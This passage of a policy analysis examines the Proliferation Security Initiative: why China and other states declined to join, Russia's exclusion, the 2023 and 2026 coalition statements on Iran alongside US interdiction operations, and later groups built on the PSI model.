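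Malaysia complicates both arguments because it reportedly agreed to act against the M/V Light almost three years before it endorsed the Statement. Its willingness had more to do with UN sanctions and American diplomacy than with a PSI norm, unless the norm had already spread to states that had not endorsed the Statement. Supporters could reasonably claim that it had, but that would be very hard to test.

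An endorsement is stronger evidence of commitment when the state takes a risk by making it. South Korea endorsed the Statement knowing that nuclear-armed North Korea would call it an act of war. Tonga and Zambia faced no comparable threat, so their endorsements are weaker evidence of what they would do under pressure. The total number of endorsements is a fair measure of how many governments are willing to support interdiction publicly, but not of how many would stop a ship.

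The ten newest endorsing states could provide better evidence because they joined within about 14 months of one another. Supporters will have a good case if, in a few years, most of these states have named a contact point, reviewed their export and transit laws and closed the gaps they found. The PSI's public list gives only the states' names, so it can't show whether they have taken these steps.

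## China's refusal and the other states that stayed out

In 2009 the National Institute for Public Policy named the eight countries it most wanted the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) to add: Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan and South Africa. It chose them for their political influence, economic weight, location or weapons-related activities. Malaysia endorsed the Statement of Interdiction Principles in 2014. The other seven are still not on the PSI's list, and neither is Russia, which joined in 2004 and later left. Russia and those seven countries together have nearly half the world's population.

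### The Yinhe, 1993

China experienced something very like a PSI interdiction ten years before the PSI existed. In July 1993 the United States told Beijing that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was carrying thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride to the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas. Both chemicals have ordinary industrial uses but can also be used to make mustard gas. China investigated and replied that neither was on board. American warships and aircraft followed the ship anyway, and the United States urged Gulf governments not to let it dock. The Yinhe waited in international waters near the Strait of Hormuz for about three weeks in August.

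China eventually agreed to an inspection in the Saudi port of Dammam. Saudi officials searched the cargo with American experts advising them, and found neither chemical. Representatives of all three governments signed a report confirming this on 4 September. China demanded an apology and compensation, but the United States refused both, saying it had acted in good faith on intelligence from several sources.

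Even if the chemicals had been aboard, the shipment probably would not have broken any treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention had opened for signature only that January and did not enter into force until 1997.

The Americans used a similar method against the M/V Light in 2011. Inspectors did open the Yinhe's containers, and the accusation turned out to be false. A Chinese official could reasonably ask what protection the PSI offers the next innocent ship. The Statement requires "good cause" for a request to search, but it has no clause on compensating an owner for the delay if the search finds nothing.

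### From no invitation to a refusal

China was absent at first because the United States did not recruit it in the spring of 2003. By early 2004 the United States was asking it to take part, but the Arms Control Association reported that China and Russia had "defied U.S. entreaties to join".

Several statements by officials in those months would have made Beijing wary. They appear in Pacific Forum CSIS's *Countering the Spread of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), a collection of papers from a meeting of Asian and Pacific research institutes in Hanoi. PSI participants insisted that the initiative was not aimed at any particular country, but unnamed Pentagon officials said its first big naval exercise was meant to send "a sharp signal to North Korea". Alexander Downer, Australia's foreign minister, called the United Nations "a synonym for an ineffective and unfocussed policy" and argued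 that this made coalitions of the willing necessary. China has a veto in the Security Council, so it was unlikely to favour a scheme whose founders spoke of the UN in this way.

### What Beijing says, and what others think it means

China has never objected to the PSI's aim. Pacific Forum CSIS quotes an early comment by its foreign ministry that some countries had "doubts over the legality and effectiveness of the measure". The ministry later explained that China shared the goal of non-proliferation but had stayed out because participants might interdict ships in ways that went beyond existing international law. In a December 2003 white paper, the Chinese government said it preferred to settle proliferation problems through dialogue and international cooperation, with the UN in a central role.

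China's legal objection is partly right. US conduct towards the Kang Nam 1 and the Light was lawful enough, but Ahlström had doubts similar to China's about stops in the territorial sea, and Bolton had reportedly wanted to go further than the Statement did. China was objecting to what participants might do, and that objection is hard to refute by quoting the Statement.

China insists on the Security Council's role out of both principle and power, since it can veto any interdiction that needs the Council's approval. But it voted for the Council's sanctions on North Korea from 2006 onwards, including Resolutions 2375 and 2397 in late 2017. According to NTI, 17 PSI states issued a statement in January 2018 supporting the upholding of those two resolutions.

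Outsiders attribute different motives to China, on weaker evidence. They most often cite its relationship with North Korea. NTI records that China and South Korea both declined to take part in an exercise Japan hosted in October 2007, reportedly because they did not want to antagonise Pyongyang. Beijing itself expressed a milder concern, that PSI action aimed at North Korea could be counterproductive, though it also promised not to let illegal North Korean shipments pass through China.

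China may also have stayed out to protect its own exports. The United States has repeatedly sanctioned Chinese companies for selling missile and chemical technology, so a coalition acting on American intelligence would probably stop Chinese goods fairly often. China also depends on oil imported by sea, which gives it reason to dislike anything that makes it more normal for foreign navies to stop merchant ships. These motives are plausible, but Indonesia raised the same legal objection without having such interests.

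China's position on interdiction has hardly changed since. In January 2026 the United States seized two tankers linked to Venezuela in the Atlantic, one of them under the Russian flag. According to Reuters' *China says US seizure of foreign vessels violates international law*, the Chinese foreign ministry called this a serious violation of international law and said that China had always opposed unilateral sanctions without the Security Council's authorisation. The ministry gave almost the same answer in June 2026, when asked about European plans to inspect and detain tankers carrying Russian oil, and called for "dialogue and consultation" (Global Times' *China opposes illegal unilateral sanctions* (2026)). Both statements concern oil rather than weapons, and neither mentions the PSI, but they use the argument that China made against it two decades earlier.

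### The two changes to Resolution 1540

Security Council Resolution 1540 of April 2004 grew out of a speech President Bush gave at the UN the previous September, and American officials saw it as closely connected with the PSI. China negotiated the resolution as a permanent member of the Security Council, and those negotiations are the best evidence of what China would and would not accept.

China obtained two changes to the resolution. Pacific Forum CSIS reports that Russia and China kept direct references to the PSI out of the final version. China also objected to the word "interdict" in an American draft, and the sponsors replaced it with a call for "cooperative action" to prevent trafficking. China's ambassador, Wang Guangya, confirmed at the time that the sponsors had dropped interdiction. China then voted for the resolution, which passed unanimously.

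Dropping the word "interdict" probably mattered less than the argument over it suggests. The paragraph only "calls upon" states to act, so it would not have given anyone new powers at sea even with the word included. Keeping the word might have let PSI participants claim that the Council had endorsed their method, but they have claimed something close to that anyway. The chairman's statement at their first-anniversary meeting, a month after the vote, highlighted the resolution as a legal framework for their activities.

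China also accepted binding duties under the resolution that go well beyond anything in the PSI. It objected to one method of enforcement, particularly at sea, rather than to binding rules in general.

### India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and South Africa

India objected largely to the lower rank it would have had in the PSI. When it first considered the initiative, a small Core Group was setting policy, and India did not want to follow rules it had no part in writing. The participants later abandoned the Core Group, which the National Institute for Public Policy says had become "increasingly politically awkward", but Dunne still described participation in 2013 as having two tiers.

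India also worried that endorsement might draw it into the SUA Protocol on crimes at sea, which PSI states were promoting. The protocol exempts nuclear trade that complies with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India has nuclear weapons and has never signed that treaty, so the exemption offered it less protection. A 2006 US law allowed civil nuclear trade with India and made India's full participation in the PSI an aim of American policy. India got the nuclear trade but still has not endorsed the Statement, though it has sent observers to exercises, including those in Japan in 2007 and Singapore in 2009.

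Indonesia gave the clearest legal reason for staying out. In March 2006 Condoleezza Rice, then US secretary of state, asked it to join, and it refused on the grounds that the PSI contravened the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Indonesia has more at stake in that convention than almost any other country, because it consists of thousands of islands and the convention recognises its sovereignty over the waters between them. In return, Indonesia must let foreign ships pass through. If it began stopping ships in passage because of their cargo, it would weaken its side of that bargain and might lead other states to question theirs. The United States has also never ratified the convention, which participants at the Hanoi meeting had already raised as a problem for American credibility.

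The Statement gives foreign navies no rights in Indonesian waters, however, and Indonesia's government seems to have seen room for cooperation. In June 2006 its defence minister said it was considering partial participation, case by case (NTI). Indonesia's objection may have had as much to do with the Strait of Malacca, where reports of American plans for patrols had alarmed Indonesia and Malaysia two years earlier.

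Pakistan has said less about its reasons for staying out, but they are easy to understand. It was the apparent customer for the missile goods aboard the Ku Wol San and the home of Abdul Qadeer Khan. It has nuclear weapons and, like India, is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A literal reading of "states of proliferation concern" could easily include it. During the debate on Resolution 1540, Pakistan also argued that the Security Council should not legislate for the whole world, although it then voted for the resolution. It was unlikely to prefer a smaller group with no mandate. Even so, it observed the Singapore exercise in 2009.

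Brazil's and South Africa's refusals are harder to explain because neither country was an obvious target. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Brazil gave up its military nuclear research. Both have long argued that the nuclear powers enforce the ban on other states acquiring nuclear weapons while neglecting their own promise to disarm, and both prefer rules that all states negotiate. These views may explain why they refused to endorse the Statement, but that is an inference from their general policy.

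Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(5) Implementing Appropriate Export Controls on Nuclear-Related Items and Technologies* (2024) lists Brazil, South Africa and China as members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which also has a limited membership and writes its own rules, so these states cannot be rejecting small groups on principle. Members of that group decide by consensus, which gives each a say over new rules. A state that endorses the PSI's Statement, however, accepts a finished text and usually gets no seat in the Operational Experts Group. That difference could matter a good deal to governments that see themselves as regional powers.

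### Some holdouts changed their minds

Thailand and Vietnam have also endorsed the Statement. Malaysia is the most instructive of the former holdouts, because it shares the Strait of Malacca with Indonesia and had been just as protective of its sovereignty there. It observed the 2009 exercise in Singapore, passed a strategic trade law in 2010, and endorsed the Statement in 2014. The law of the sea did not change in those years, but Malaysia apparently came to think that endorsement had few drawbacks, perhaps because it could now act on its own terms under its own laws.

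That sequence gives some hope to anyone trying to recruit Indonesia, but the larger countries show no sign of following it. Some smaller ones have stalled too. In February 2024 TASS reported that The Gambia, Guinea-Bissau, Malawi and Nigeria were ready to join soon. The Gambia, Guinea-Bissau and Nigeria have since joined, but Malawi is not on the list of participants.

### Russia, from endorsement to exclusion

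Russia had shared many of China's doubts. It worried about the effect on North Korea and feared that the PSI would encourage the United States to act alone and outside the law. It nevertheless joined in May 2004, on the initiative's first anniversary, and went straight into the Core Group. Bolton was visibly pleased and called Russia "a great naval power", according to the Arms Control Association, although American officials often said that formal membership was unimportant. China was now the only permanent member of the Security Council outside the PSI.

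Russia's practical contribution was modest. It took part in the Singapore exercise in 2009 but apparently never hosted an exercise itself. When Italy excluded it in October 2022, its foreign ministry said that Russia had for years defended the principle of "not targeting any countries" and had opposed seizures that broke international or national law (TASS). These objections are close to China's, but Russia raised them as a participant.

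Before the 2022 exclusion, the participants had also kept Russia out of similar meetings in 2014 and 2015, after its intervention in Crimea, according to the Italian Foreign Ministry's *Rome hosts Operational Experts Group session (Proliferation Security Initiative)* (2022). The ministry said that Italy had consulted the main participants and warned Moscow in advance. It attributed the 2022 exclusion to the invasion of Ukraine and Russia's uncooperative behaviour in disarmament talks, above all its refusal that August to accept the final document of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference.

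Sources disagree on when Russia left. TASS says it suspended its participation in 2022, while the Arms Control Association's *Arms Control and Proliferation Profile* (2025) says it took part until 2023. The published totals are consistent with a departure at about that time. The Arms Control Association counted 107 endorsing states in 2019, and Miller counted 106 in June 2023, but neither explains the difference. The Statement has no procedure for leaving, so there may never have been a formal date. Belarus, Russia's closest ally, is still listed as an endorser.

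The PSI lost few ships or exercises when Russia left. Russia did more damage in the Security Council in 2024, when it vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions on North Korea, as reported in the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. China abstained. The panel had produced much of the public evidence on how North Korea moved its cargoes, including the finding about foreign flags that Crail obtained in 2011. PSI states can replace some of that evidence with their own intelligence, but other governments may find it less convincing than a UN report.

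### Which routes the absences leave open

The effect of the absences is easiest to see in air routes. A plane can fly from North Korea to Iran over China and Pakistan without entering the airspace of any endorsing state. Now that Russia has left, it could also fly north of Central Asia and down over the Caspian Sea. The Central Asian republics and Mongolia have all endorsed the Statement and could in principle refuse passage, but either route avoids their airspace. These gaps matter because smugglers had reportedly begun to favour aircraft for their most sensitive goods.

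At sea, a state's absence from the initiative matters more if a ship has to stop there. A freighter leaving North Korea for the Indian Ocean can avoid Singapore and Malaysia by taking the Sunda or Lombok Strait, both entirely within Indonesia. A ship travelling from Asia to the Mediterranean goes either through the Suez Canal, which Egypt controls, or round South Africa. But even an endorsing state on those coasts could do little against a foreign ship that sailed past. The BBC China went through the Suez Canal without trouble, and the four governments still intercepted its cargo in Italy.

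Ports matter more, because most PSI interdictions take place there, according to Dunne. Mainland China has about six of the world's ten busiest container ports, and its factories make many of the dual-use goods that a weapons programme might buy. A container shipped directly from Shanghai to Iran passes through no endorsing state's port. If it changes ships in Singapore, Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, customs officers there have a chance to open it. The coalition is therefore much better placed to stop goods along trans-shipment routes than at one of their most important sources.

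Ship registration is the smallest part of the problem, but it still matters. In 2004 Pacific Forum CSIS estimated that the 62 states at the first-anniversary meeting could give rapid consent for searches of about 46 percent of the world's shipping fleet, if all of them cooperated fully. American boarding agreements have since increased the share of the fleet for which the United States can quickly request consent. Hong Kong's register is one of the largest still outside the initiative, and a request to search a ship on it is in practice a request to China.

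### What the absent states have done anyway

Several states that have not endorsed the Initiative have still stopped shipments. In the summer of 2003, while the founders were drafting the Statement without it, China reportedly acted on an American tip and stopped a North Korea-bound shipment of tributyl phosphate, a solvent used to extract plutonium. In July 2009, Chinese customs officers on the North Korean border found about 70 kilograms of vanadium, a metal that strengthens steel, hidden in a truck.

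In late 2009, South Africa seized North Korean tank parts bound for the Republic of Congo and reported the seizure to the Security Council's sanctions committee. It also prosecuted members of Khan's network on its territory. Besides searching the Ku Wol San, India removed an industrial autoclave in 2020 from a ship travelling from China to Karachi, because Indian experts judged that Pakistan could use it to make missiles.

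These cases show that national law and UN sanctions can achieve much of what the initiative is meant to, but not how reliably states outside it will cooperate. India has an obvious interest in keeping missile parts from reaching Pakistan and may be less eager to act when the buyer is a friendly country. China acted on its own border, where it controlled the publicity and what happened to the goods. No outsider knows how many American requests it refused. An endorsing state can also refuse, but it has at least publicly promised to cooperate.

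A state's absence from the initiative matters less than a map of its participants would suggest if that state already has good laws and its own reasons to act. It matters most when the cargo comes from the state's own companies or is going to its friends. China's trade with Iran and North Korea often meets both conditions, and endorsing the initiative might not have changed how China handled that trade.

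### If the founders had invited China

The Americans arguably should have brought China in at the start. India's resentment of the Core Group shows that governments care about who writes the rules. China might have been less suspicious of a text it had helped draft, and Indonesia, Pakistan and others would have found it harder to describe the PSI as a Western club. Beijing was also willing to cooperate in 2003, if the report about the tributyl phosphate is right.

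The negotiations on Resolution 1540 suggest what would have happened if China had helped negotiate the Statement. They took about seven months from Bush's speech to the vote, more than twice as long as the founders needed for the Statement. China accepted binding duties on export control but removed interdiction, which was the purpose of the PSI. In the summer of 2003 it would probably also have resisted the naming of North Korea at Brisbane, the promise to act "either alone or in concert", and the rule that the participants in each operation choose its target. The founders could have dropped all of these and produced a statement in favour of better export controls, but most of them already belonged to groups that had issued such statements.

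The American requests of early 2004 also offer a partial test of whether China stayed out because it had been excluded from the drafting. The Statement was public by then, and Russia accepted the text unchanged that May, but China still refused. Exclusion may have hardened its position, though its main objection seems to have been that a group of states could stop ships without Security Council authorization, and an earlier invitation would not have removed that objection.

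The founders could have tried a smaller concession, such as showing Beijing the draft before the Paris meeting or letting it observe without a say over the text. India, Pakistan and Malaysia later observed exercises on similar terms, and Malaysia eventually endorsed the initiative. China might well have declined, as it did for the 2007 exercise in Japan. But it would have had less reason to say that others had made the rules without its knowledge, and the founders would still have had their text by September.

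## Iran, 2023 to 2026: the coalition beside sanctions and armed force

### Forty-seven signatures in October 2023

The founders of the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) agreed in 2003 that Iran was a state of particular concern, but did not name it in the Statement of Interdiction Principles. On 18 October 2023, 47 endorsing states publicly named Iran and promised to keep missile technology from moving to or from the country, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement on UN Security Council resolution 2231 Transition Day* (2023).

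They chose that date because UN limits on Iran's missile programme were due to lapse. The limits came from Resolution 2231, in which the Security Council endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). Under the deal, Iran accepted restrictions on its nuclear work in return for sanctions relief. The signatories argued that the Council had expected Iran to build confidence in its peaceful intentions and that Iran had not done so.

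Their four commitments closely follow the four paragraphs of the 2003 Statement. The states pledged to interdict missile-related goods (including drone parts), exchange information quickly, review their laws, and take specific actions to support interdictions.

Until then, a customs officer who found missile parts bound for Iran could rely on national rules implementing the UN ban. Afterwards, the officer needed another national rule, such as an export-control law. The signatories' promise could not replace the ban, but a government seeking help with a shipment now knew which others still wanted to stop such transfers.

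The 47 signatories made up about 44 percent of the 106 states that had endorsed the Statement by that summer. Thirty-two were European, including every member of the European Union except Malta. Bahrain and Israel were the only signatories from the Middle East, and Morocco the only one from Africa. Singapore, Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and Turkey did not sign, although goods for Iran could easily pass through any of them. Of the 11 flag states that have ship-boarding agreements with the United States, five signed: Panama, Belize, Croatia, Cyprus, and Antigua and Barbuda. The governments that did not sign may have objected to the text or simply not answered in time.

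### How the UN sanctions came back, if they did

Britain, France and Germany (the E3) went further on 28 August 2025, when they triggered "snapback". This procedure in Resolution 2231 let a party to the nuclear deal notify the Council of what it believed to be significant non-performance. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the old sanctions lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Without one, the sanctions would return automatically, so no veto could stop them.

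The Council rejected such a resolution on 19 September. In the view of the E3 and the United States, six resolutions adopted between 2006 and 2010 came back into force at 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September. The G7 foreign ministers welcomed their return in the *G7 Foreign Ministers Statement on Iran Sanctions Snapback* (Global Affairs Canada, 2025). Iran's Foreign Ministry called it "illegal and unjustified" in its *Statement by the Foreign Ministry of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

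At a Council meeting on 9 June 2026, Russia argued that the E3's letter was not a valid notification (UN Transcripts, *Non-proliferation*, 2026, automatic transcript). It said the three governments had lost the right to use the procedure because they had broken the nuclear deal and Resolution 2231 themselves. It also said they had skipped the deal's dispute process, which they should have completed in Vienna before going to the Council. Russia concluded that the vote of 19 September had no legal effect and that Resolution 2231 had expired on schedule on 18 October 2025, with all its restrictions. China added that the Council had never agreed that the E3 were entitled to act.

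Britain and France replied that they had followed the resolution's procedure exactly. France pointed out that the Council had rejected continued relief in a clear vote, and that the UN Secretariat and the International Atomic Energy Agency had since treated the old resolutions as in force. It also defended the decision on its merits, arguing that no civilian programme could justify Iran's stockpile of more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent.

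The European case seems stronger on procedure, because the E3 were still parties to the deal and the Council did not adopt the resolution that would have kept the sanctions lifted. Russia's best argument is that a state should not benefit from an agreement it has broken, but Russia needs to show that the E3 broke the deal and lost their right to notify as a result. No court has ruled on either question. The Council voted 11 to 2, with two abstentions, to go ahead with the June meeting, but that vote was on the agenda and did not settle the legal dispute.

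Because of this dispute, Russia and China blocked the quarterly report of the restored sanctions committee, and Russia promised to resist any revival of the committee's panel of experts. China, the source of many goods that Iran wants, does not accept that the restored resolutions oblige it to stop shipments of them. An endorsing state that accepts this obligation can seize banned cargo in its ports.

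### Prague and the second statement

In January 2026 the United States and 40 other countries met in Prague to discuss how to enforce the restored resolutions. According to Iran Watch's *Implementation of Iran-Related United Nations Security Council Resolutions* (2026), which reproduces the American announcement, several participating countries intended to receive American technical help. The work resembled that done at PSI workshops, but the announcement does not mention the PSI. The United States could evidently gather a group of similar size without using the coalition's name.

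War began on 28 February, when Israel and the United States attacked Iran. The two sides agreed a ceasefire on 8 April, and on 18 June Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum on ending the war. Xinhua's *Iran to pursue U.S. seizure of commercial ship during truce* (2026) reports that they failed to make enough progress towards a final agreement by their 17 August deadline.

PSI states issued their second statement on Iran during that stalemate, on 2 October 2026. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus signs joint statement calling for reinstatement of UN restrictions on Iran* (2026) reports 56 signatories, or about 48 percent of the 116 endorsing states. The signatories repeated the earlier promises on information, laws and interdiction. The Jerusalem Post reports that they also called on every UN member to implement the restored resolutions.

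The new statement also went further than the old one. The signatories promised to stop any goods covered by the restored UN arms restrictions, including conventional weapons, whereas the PSI began as a coalition against weapons of mass destruction. They also expressed support for Operation Economic Outcast, an American sanctions campaign. Other governments had no say over that campaign's targets, and the restored resolutions do not require them to support it.

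*ایران کے خلاف اسنیپ بیک میکانزم، امریکہ اور اتحادیوں کا مشترکہ بیان* (2026), from the Iranian news agency Mehr News, gives a partial list of signatories, with 37 names in English alphabetical order, ending at New Zealand. If the list is accurate that far, eight states in that part of the alphabet had joined since 2023. Liberia and the Marshall Islands matter most because of their large ship registers. Belgium and Luxembourg, which signed in 2023, are missing, perhaps because the agency made an error. Malaysia is still absent, as are Benin, Equatorial Guinea, Ghana, Guinea-Bissau and Madagascar, which all endorsed the Statement of Interdiction Principles in 2024.

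The governments that signed did not necessarily support the war. According to Daily Baltic's *Lithuania joins statement backing UN sanctions on Iran* (2026), Lithuania said it had signed to strengthen the nuclear non-proliferation regime. Mehr complained that the signatories, who included Israel, had said nothing about Israel's nuclear arsenal.

### Three operations without a PSI label

American forces also acted against Iran's trade directly.

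| Operation | Cargo | Who took part | Legal ground the United States gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raid on a ship from China, November 2025 | Dual-use components | US special operations and conventional forces | None in public |
| Boarding of the tanker Tifani, 21 April 2026 | Iranian crude oil | US forces | The right to visit a stateless ship |
| Blockade of Iranian ports, from 13 April 2026 | Any, with exceptions for humanitarian supplies | US forces | The president's proclamation and the law of naval warfare |

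Neither the American announcements of the boarding and the blockade nor the officials who described the raid to reporters mentioned the PSI, although the State Department used to credit the coalition with almost any suitable operation.

### The raid off Sri Lanka

The raid came closest to what the PSI was founded to do. Faucon and Seligman (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *U.S. Forces Raid Ship, Seize Cargo Headed to Iran From China* that an American team boarded the ship several hundred miles off Sri Lanka, confiscated part of its cargo and let it sail on. The Americans later destroyed the confiscated goods. One official said the components could be useful for conventional weapons, and another said they were going to companies that buy parts for Iran's missile programme.

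US Indo-Pacific Command, which carried out the raid, declined to comment, and the reporters could not determine the ship's name or owner. Without knowing the ship's flag, nobody outside government can tell whether the boarding was lawful. The flag state may have consented, possibly under one of the 11 boarding agreements, or the ship may have had no nationality. If the restored resolutions are in force, they would help to justify keeping the goods, but not boarding the ship.

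The Maritime Executive (2025), a trade publication, suggested that the ship was probably the Honestar and that the cargo consisted of instruments such as spectrometers and gyroscopes. The Wall Street Journal also mentioned such instruments, but only when it quoted an analyst on what Chinese companies typically supply. The Maritime Executive's account of the cargo may therefore come from a misreading.

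### The Tifani and the oil trade

Argus Media's *US seizes sanctioned VLCC in Indian Ocean* (2026) reports that the Tifani, a tanker that can carry two million barrels, loaded crude at Iran's Kharg Island terminal on 5 April, eight days before the blockade began. American forces boarded it south of the Bay of Bengal. The Pentagon called the operation a "right-of-visit, maritime interdiction" of a "stateless sanctioned" ship, and USINDOPACOM (2026) used nearly the same words in June for another tanker, the Davina.

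A warship may board a stateless ship, and the Tifani may well have been stateless. Just Security's *Five “Blockades” and One Legal Problem* calls it Botswana-flagged but adds that it had used four names and that its current flag was listed as "not known". Seizing the ship and its oil requires further justification. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Beyond the Blockaded Area*, statelessness permits the boarding but does not by itself let a navy enforce its own country's sanctions. The law of naval warfare doesn't easily justify the seizure either, because contraband means goods on their way to an enemy, and this oil was leaving Iran.

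The PSI covers weapons and the materials used to make them, so it offers no basis for stopping crude oil. Just Security mentions the PSI boarding agreements as a separate authority for weapons cargoes outside the war zone. It says these agreements allow boarding without separate consent from the flag state. That claim is too broad, since Belize, for one, kept the right to refuse.

### The blockade

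President Trump announced a blockade of the whole Strait of Hormuz on 12 April, after talks in Islamabad had collapsed. Rogiers (2026), in *A Blockade by the Book*, notes that within a day US Central Command (CENTCOM) narrowed the order to ships of all nations entering or leaving Iranian ports, leaving traffic to other Gulf ports alone. This correction mattered legally because a blockade must not bar access to neutral countries.

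A blockade is an act of war. The state imposing it can stop a neutral ship on the high seas without asking the flag state, if it has declared the blockade, applies it impartially and has enough ships to enforce it. Just Security finds that the blockade of Iranian ports met these conditions. It is much more critical of an extension on 16 April, under which the United States claimed a right to search ships anywhere outside neutral waters if they were Iranian, suspected of carrying contraband or under US Treasury sanctions. The law of naval warfare does not allow the United States to search a neutral ship merely because the Treasury has sanctioned it.

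A blockade can also follow the rules of naval warfare even if the war itself is illegal. Just Security's *Blockade and Article 2(4) of the UN Charter* describes the war as "widely regarded as a serious breach" of the Charter. PSI states had told critics for two decades that they acted with consent and within peacetime law, but the United States, their most powerful member, was now stopping merchant ships on a different legal basis.

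The force used was also far greater than anything in the PSI's record. On 19 April an American destroyer fired into the engine room of the Touska, an Iranian container ship that had refused repeated orders to divert, and marines boarded it. The head of Iran's state shipping line told Iranian media that the ship was carrying medicines, including supplies for dialysis patients, and that Iran would go to international courts.

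The United States lifted the blockade during the summer talks and resumed it on 14 July, according to Seapower Magazine's *CENTCOM Maintains Strict Enforcement of U.S. Blockade Against Iran* (2026). Between then and 27 November, American forces redirected 158 ships. AP's *US military says it disabled another ship* reports that at least 15 ships have been disabled since April. An American strike on one of them, the tanker Settebello, killed three Indian sailors in June, and the head of the International Maritime Organization condemned the strike.

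Some of the disabled ships flew the flags of PSI states. The Pacific Archer, which American aircraft hit on 26 November, was registered in Palau. *135 ships turned around as US ramps up naval blockade of Iran* (Hilotin, 2026) identifies another as the Panama-flagged Ocean Molica. Both countries had signed the 2023 statement on Iran. Under their PSI commitments, they could expect the US Navy to ask before searching one of their ships for weapons, but under the blockade the navy could disable the ship without asking.

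### What the coalition added

Most of the 2023 signatories would probably have restricted missile trade with Iran without the PSI. EU members, which adopt sanctions jointly, provided 26 of the 47 signatures. Signatures add more when they come from governments outside the usual sanctions coalitions, especially those with large ship registers. Liberia and the Marshall Islands apparently joined in 2026, which is therefore more useful than another European signature. Both already had boarding agreements with the United States, but they have now publicly committed to acting against Iranian cargoes in particular.

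The coalition could also help stop goods that a naval blockade in the Gulf of Oman cannot, because they reach Iran by air, overland or across the Caspian Sea. In November 2026 CENTCOM set up Task Force Iron Gate, a staff of about 20 in Florida, to disrupt those routes. Gulf News' *US military targets IRGC weapons routes through Caspian Sea* (2026) lists Russian shipping, Central Asian land transport and Chinese air freight among Iran's channels. It found no confirmed Iron Gate seizure by 12 November and no announced agreement with Iran's neighbours.

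The PSI already has some of the contacts such a task force needs, notably in the Central Asian republics, which could inspect trucks and refuse overflights. But these states also trade with Russia, China and Iran, and cooperating with an American command during a war would be much riskier for them than attending a PSI workshop. No public source shows Iron Gate using PSI channels.

Trans-shipment ports could be even more valuable. But Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates did not sign in 2023, and Malaysia appears not to have signed in 2026 either. They may still help quietly, as Malaysia reportedly agreed to do in the case of the M/V Light, so a missing signature is only weak evidence that a country will not cooperate.

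The two statements contain no figures for interdictions. The promise to share intelligence may have had effects, but there is no public case of a signatory acting on shared information about Iran and citing either statement. On the available evidence, the coalition added political support and a list of willing governments, while the visible enforcement came from national sanctions and the US Navy.

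### Whether taking sides costs support

The 2026 statement makes it harder for PSI participants to tell hesitant governments that the initiative is not aimed at any particular country, because PSI states named one side in a war and backed the other side's sanctions campaign. In June, Russia had already accused Western governments of ignoring attacks on Iranian nuclear sites under international safeguards. A government that shares this view may see little difference between helping to stop missile parts and helping the American war effort. The deaths of three Indian sailors also make it harder to persuade India to join, which the United States has tried to do for 20 years.

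The figures do not yet show a loss of support. Nine more states signed in 2026 than in 2023, and no endorsing state is known to have withdrawn because of the war. Attendance at the annual Asia-Pacific exercise rose slightly in 2026. New endorsements have stopped, but the last one came almost a year before the war.

The PSI's loose form has probably protected it. A treaty body might have needed a vote on Iran, forcing every member to choose a side. PSI states that disliked the text could decline to sign it and still attend the next exercise. The drawback is that "PSI statement" now means a statement by slightly fewer than half of the endorsing states, and outsiders may not realize that the rest did not sign.

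The signatories took an avoidable risk by endorsing Operation Economic Outcast. They could have made the same promises on intelligence and interdiction without that endorsement, and limited them to nuclear and missile goods. Singapore or the United Arab Emirates would have found such a text easier to sign.

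## Groups built on the same pattern, from nuclear terrorism to AI and biology

By 2009 several officials who had helped create the PSI were recommending its form for other problems, so they were partly judging their own work. Robert Joseph, Susan Koch and colleagues made the case in a National Institute for Public Policy study subtitled *A Model for Future International Collaboration*.

### The "PSI model"

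The study's summary lists 11 features. Participants agree on explicit principles, which national leaders publicly support. They accept no new legal duties, set up no central bureaucracy, and need consensus only on the founding principles and a few points of procedure. Membership is as broad as the purpose allows, and each state chooses which activities to join. A working group of practitioners meets from time to time. Participants share what they learn, adapt their methods, and focus on action. The full chapter adds a twelfth, compatibility with existing law.

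The authors thought only one element on the list was essential, a "commitment by a core group to action in pursuit of shared goals", and did not expect other groups to copy the whole list. They concluded that the model, defined this way, was "very much the wave of the future". But this definition would cover almost any alliance or joint project, so we learn little about the PSI from a group that meets it. The full list is more useful because it shows which features a new group has kept or dropped.

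One of the study's smaller examples is the Global Maritime Partnership, which Admiral Mike Mullen, then head of the US Navy, proposed in September 2005. Navies would work together against piracy, terrorism, smuggling and natural disasters. Mullen named the PSI as his model. Almost four years later, the partnership still had no meetings, exercises or statement of principles.

A scheme to stop arms smuggling into Gaza was set up in about two months. Israel and the United States signed a memorandum on 16 January 2009, Denmark hosted a workshop on 5 February, and in March the United States and eight NATO and PSI partners adopted a programme of action. Spain attended the workshop but did not adopt the programme. Like the PSI, the scheme had an American sponsor and created no legal duties. Its speed probably had more to do with its single narrow task and its small group of close allies than with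 the form it shared with the PSI.

### The Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism

The study's main example was the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism (GICNT), which Bush and Vladimir Putin announced in St Petersburg on 15 July 2006. It was meant to help states prevent, detect and respond to terrorist attacks with nuclear or radioactive material. According to NTI's *Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism (GICNT)*, 13 governments adopted its Statement of Principles in Rabat that October. Joseph and Sergey Kislyak, Russia's deputy foreign minister, led the meeting, so Joseph had a personal stake in this example as well.

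The Statement has eight commitments, which are political promises like those in the PSI. Partners promised, for example, to guard nuclear material and civilian nuclear sites, improve their ability to detect smuggling, deny terrorists money and refuge, and make sure their laws allowed them to prosecute offenders.

The GICNT differed from the PSI mainly in its leadership. The United States and Russia co-chaired it throughout its active life. A state that wanted to join wrote to the co-chairs and became a partner once they agreed, which gave them a veto that no state has in the PSI.

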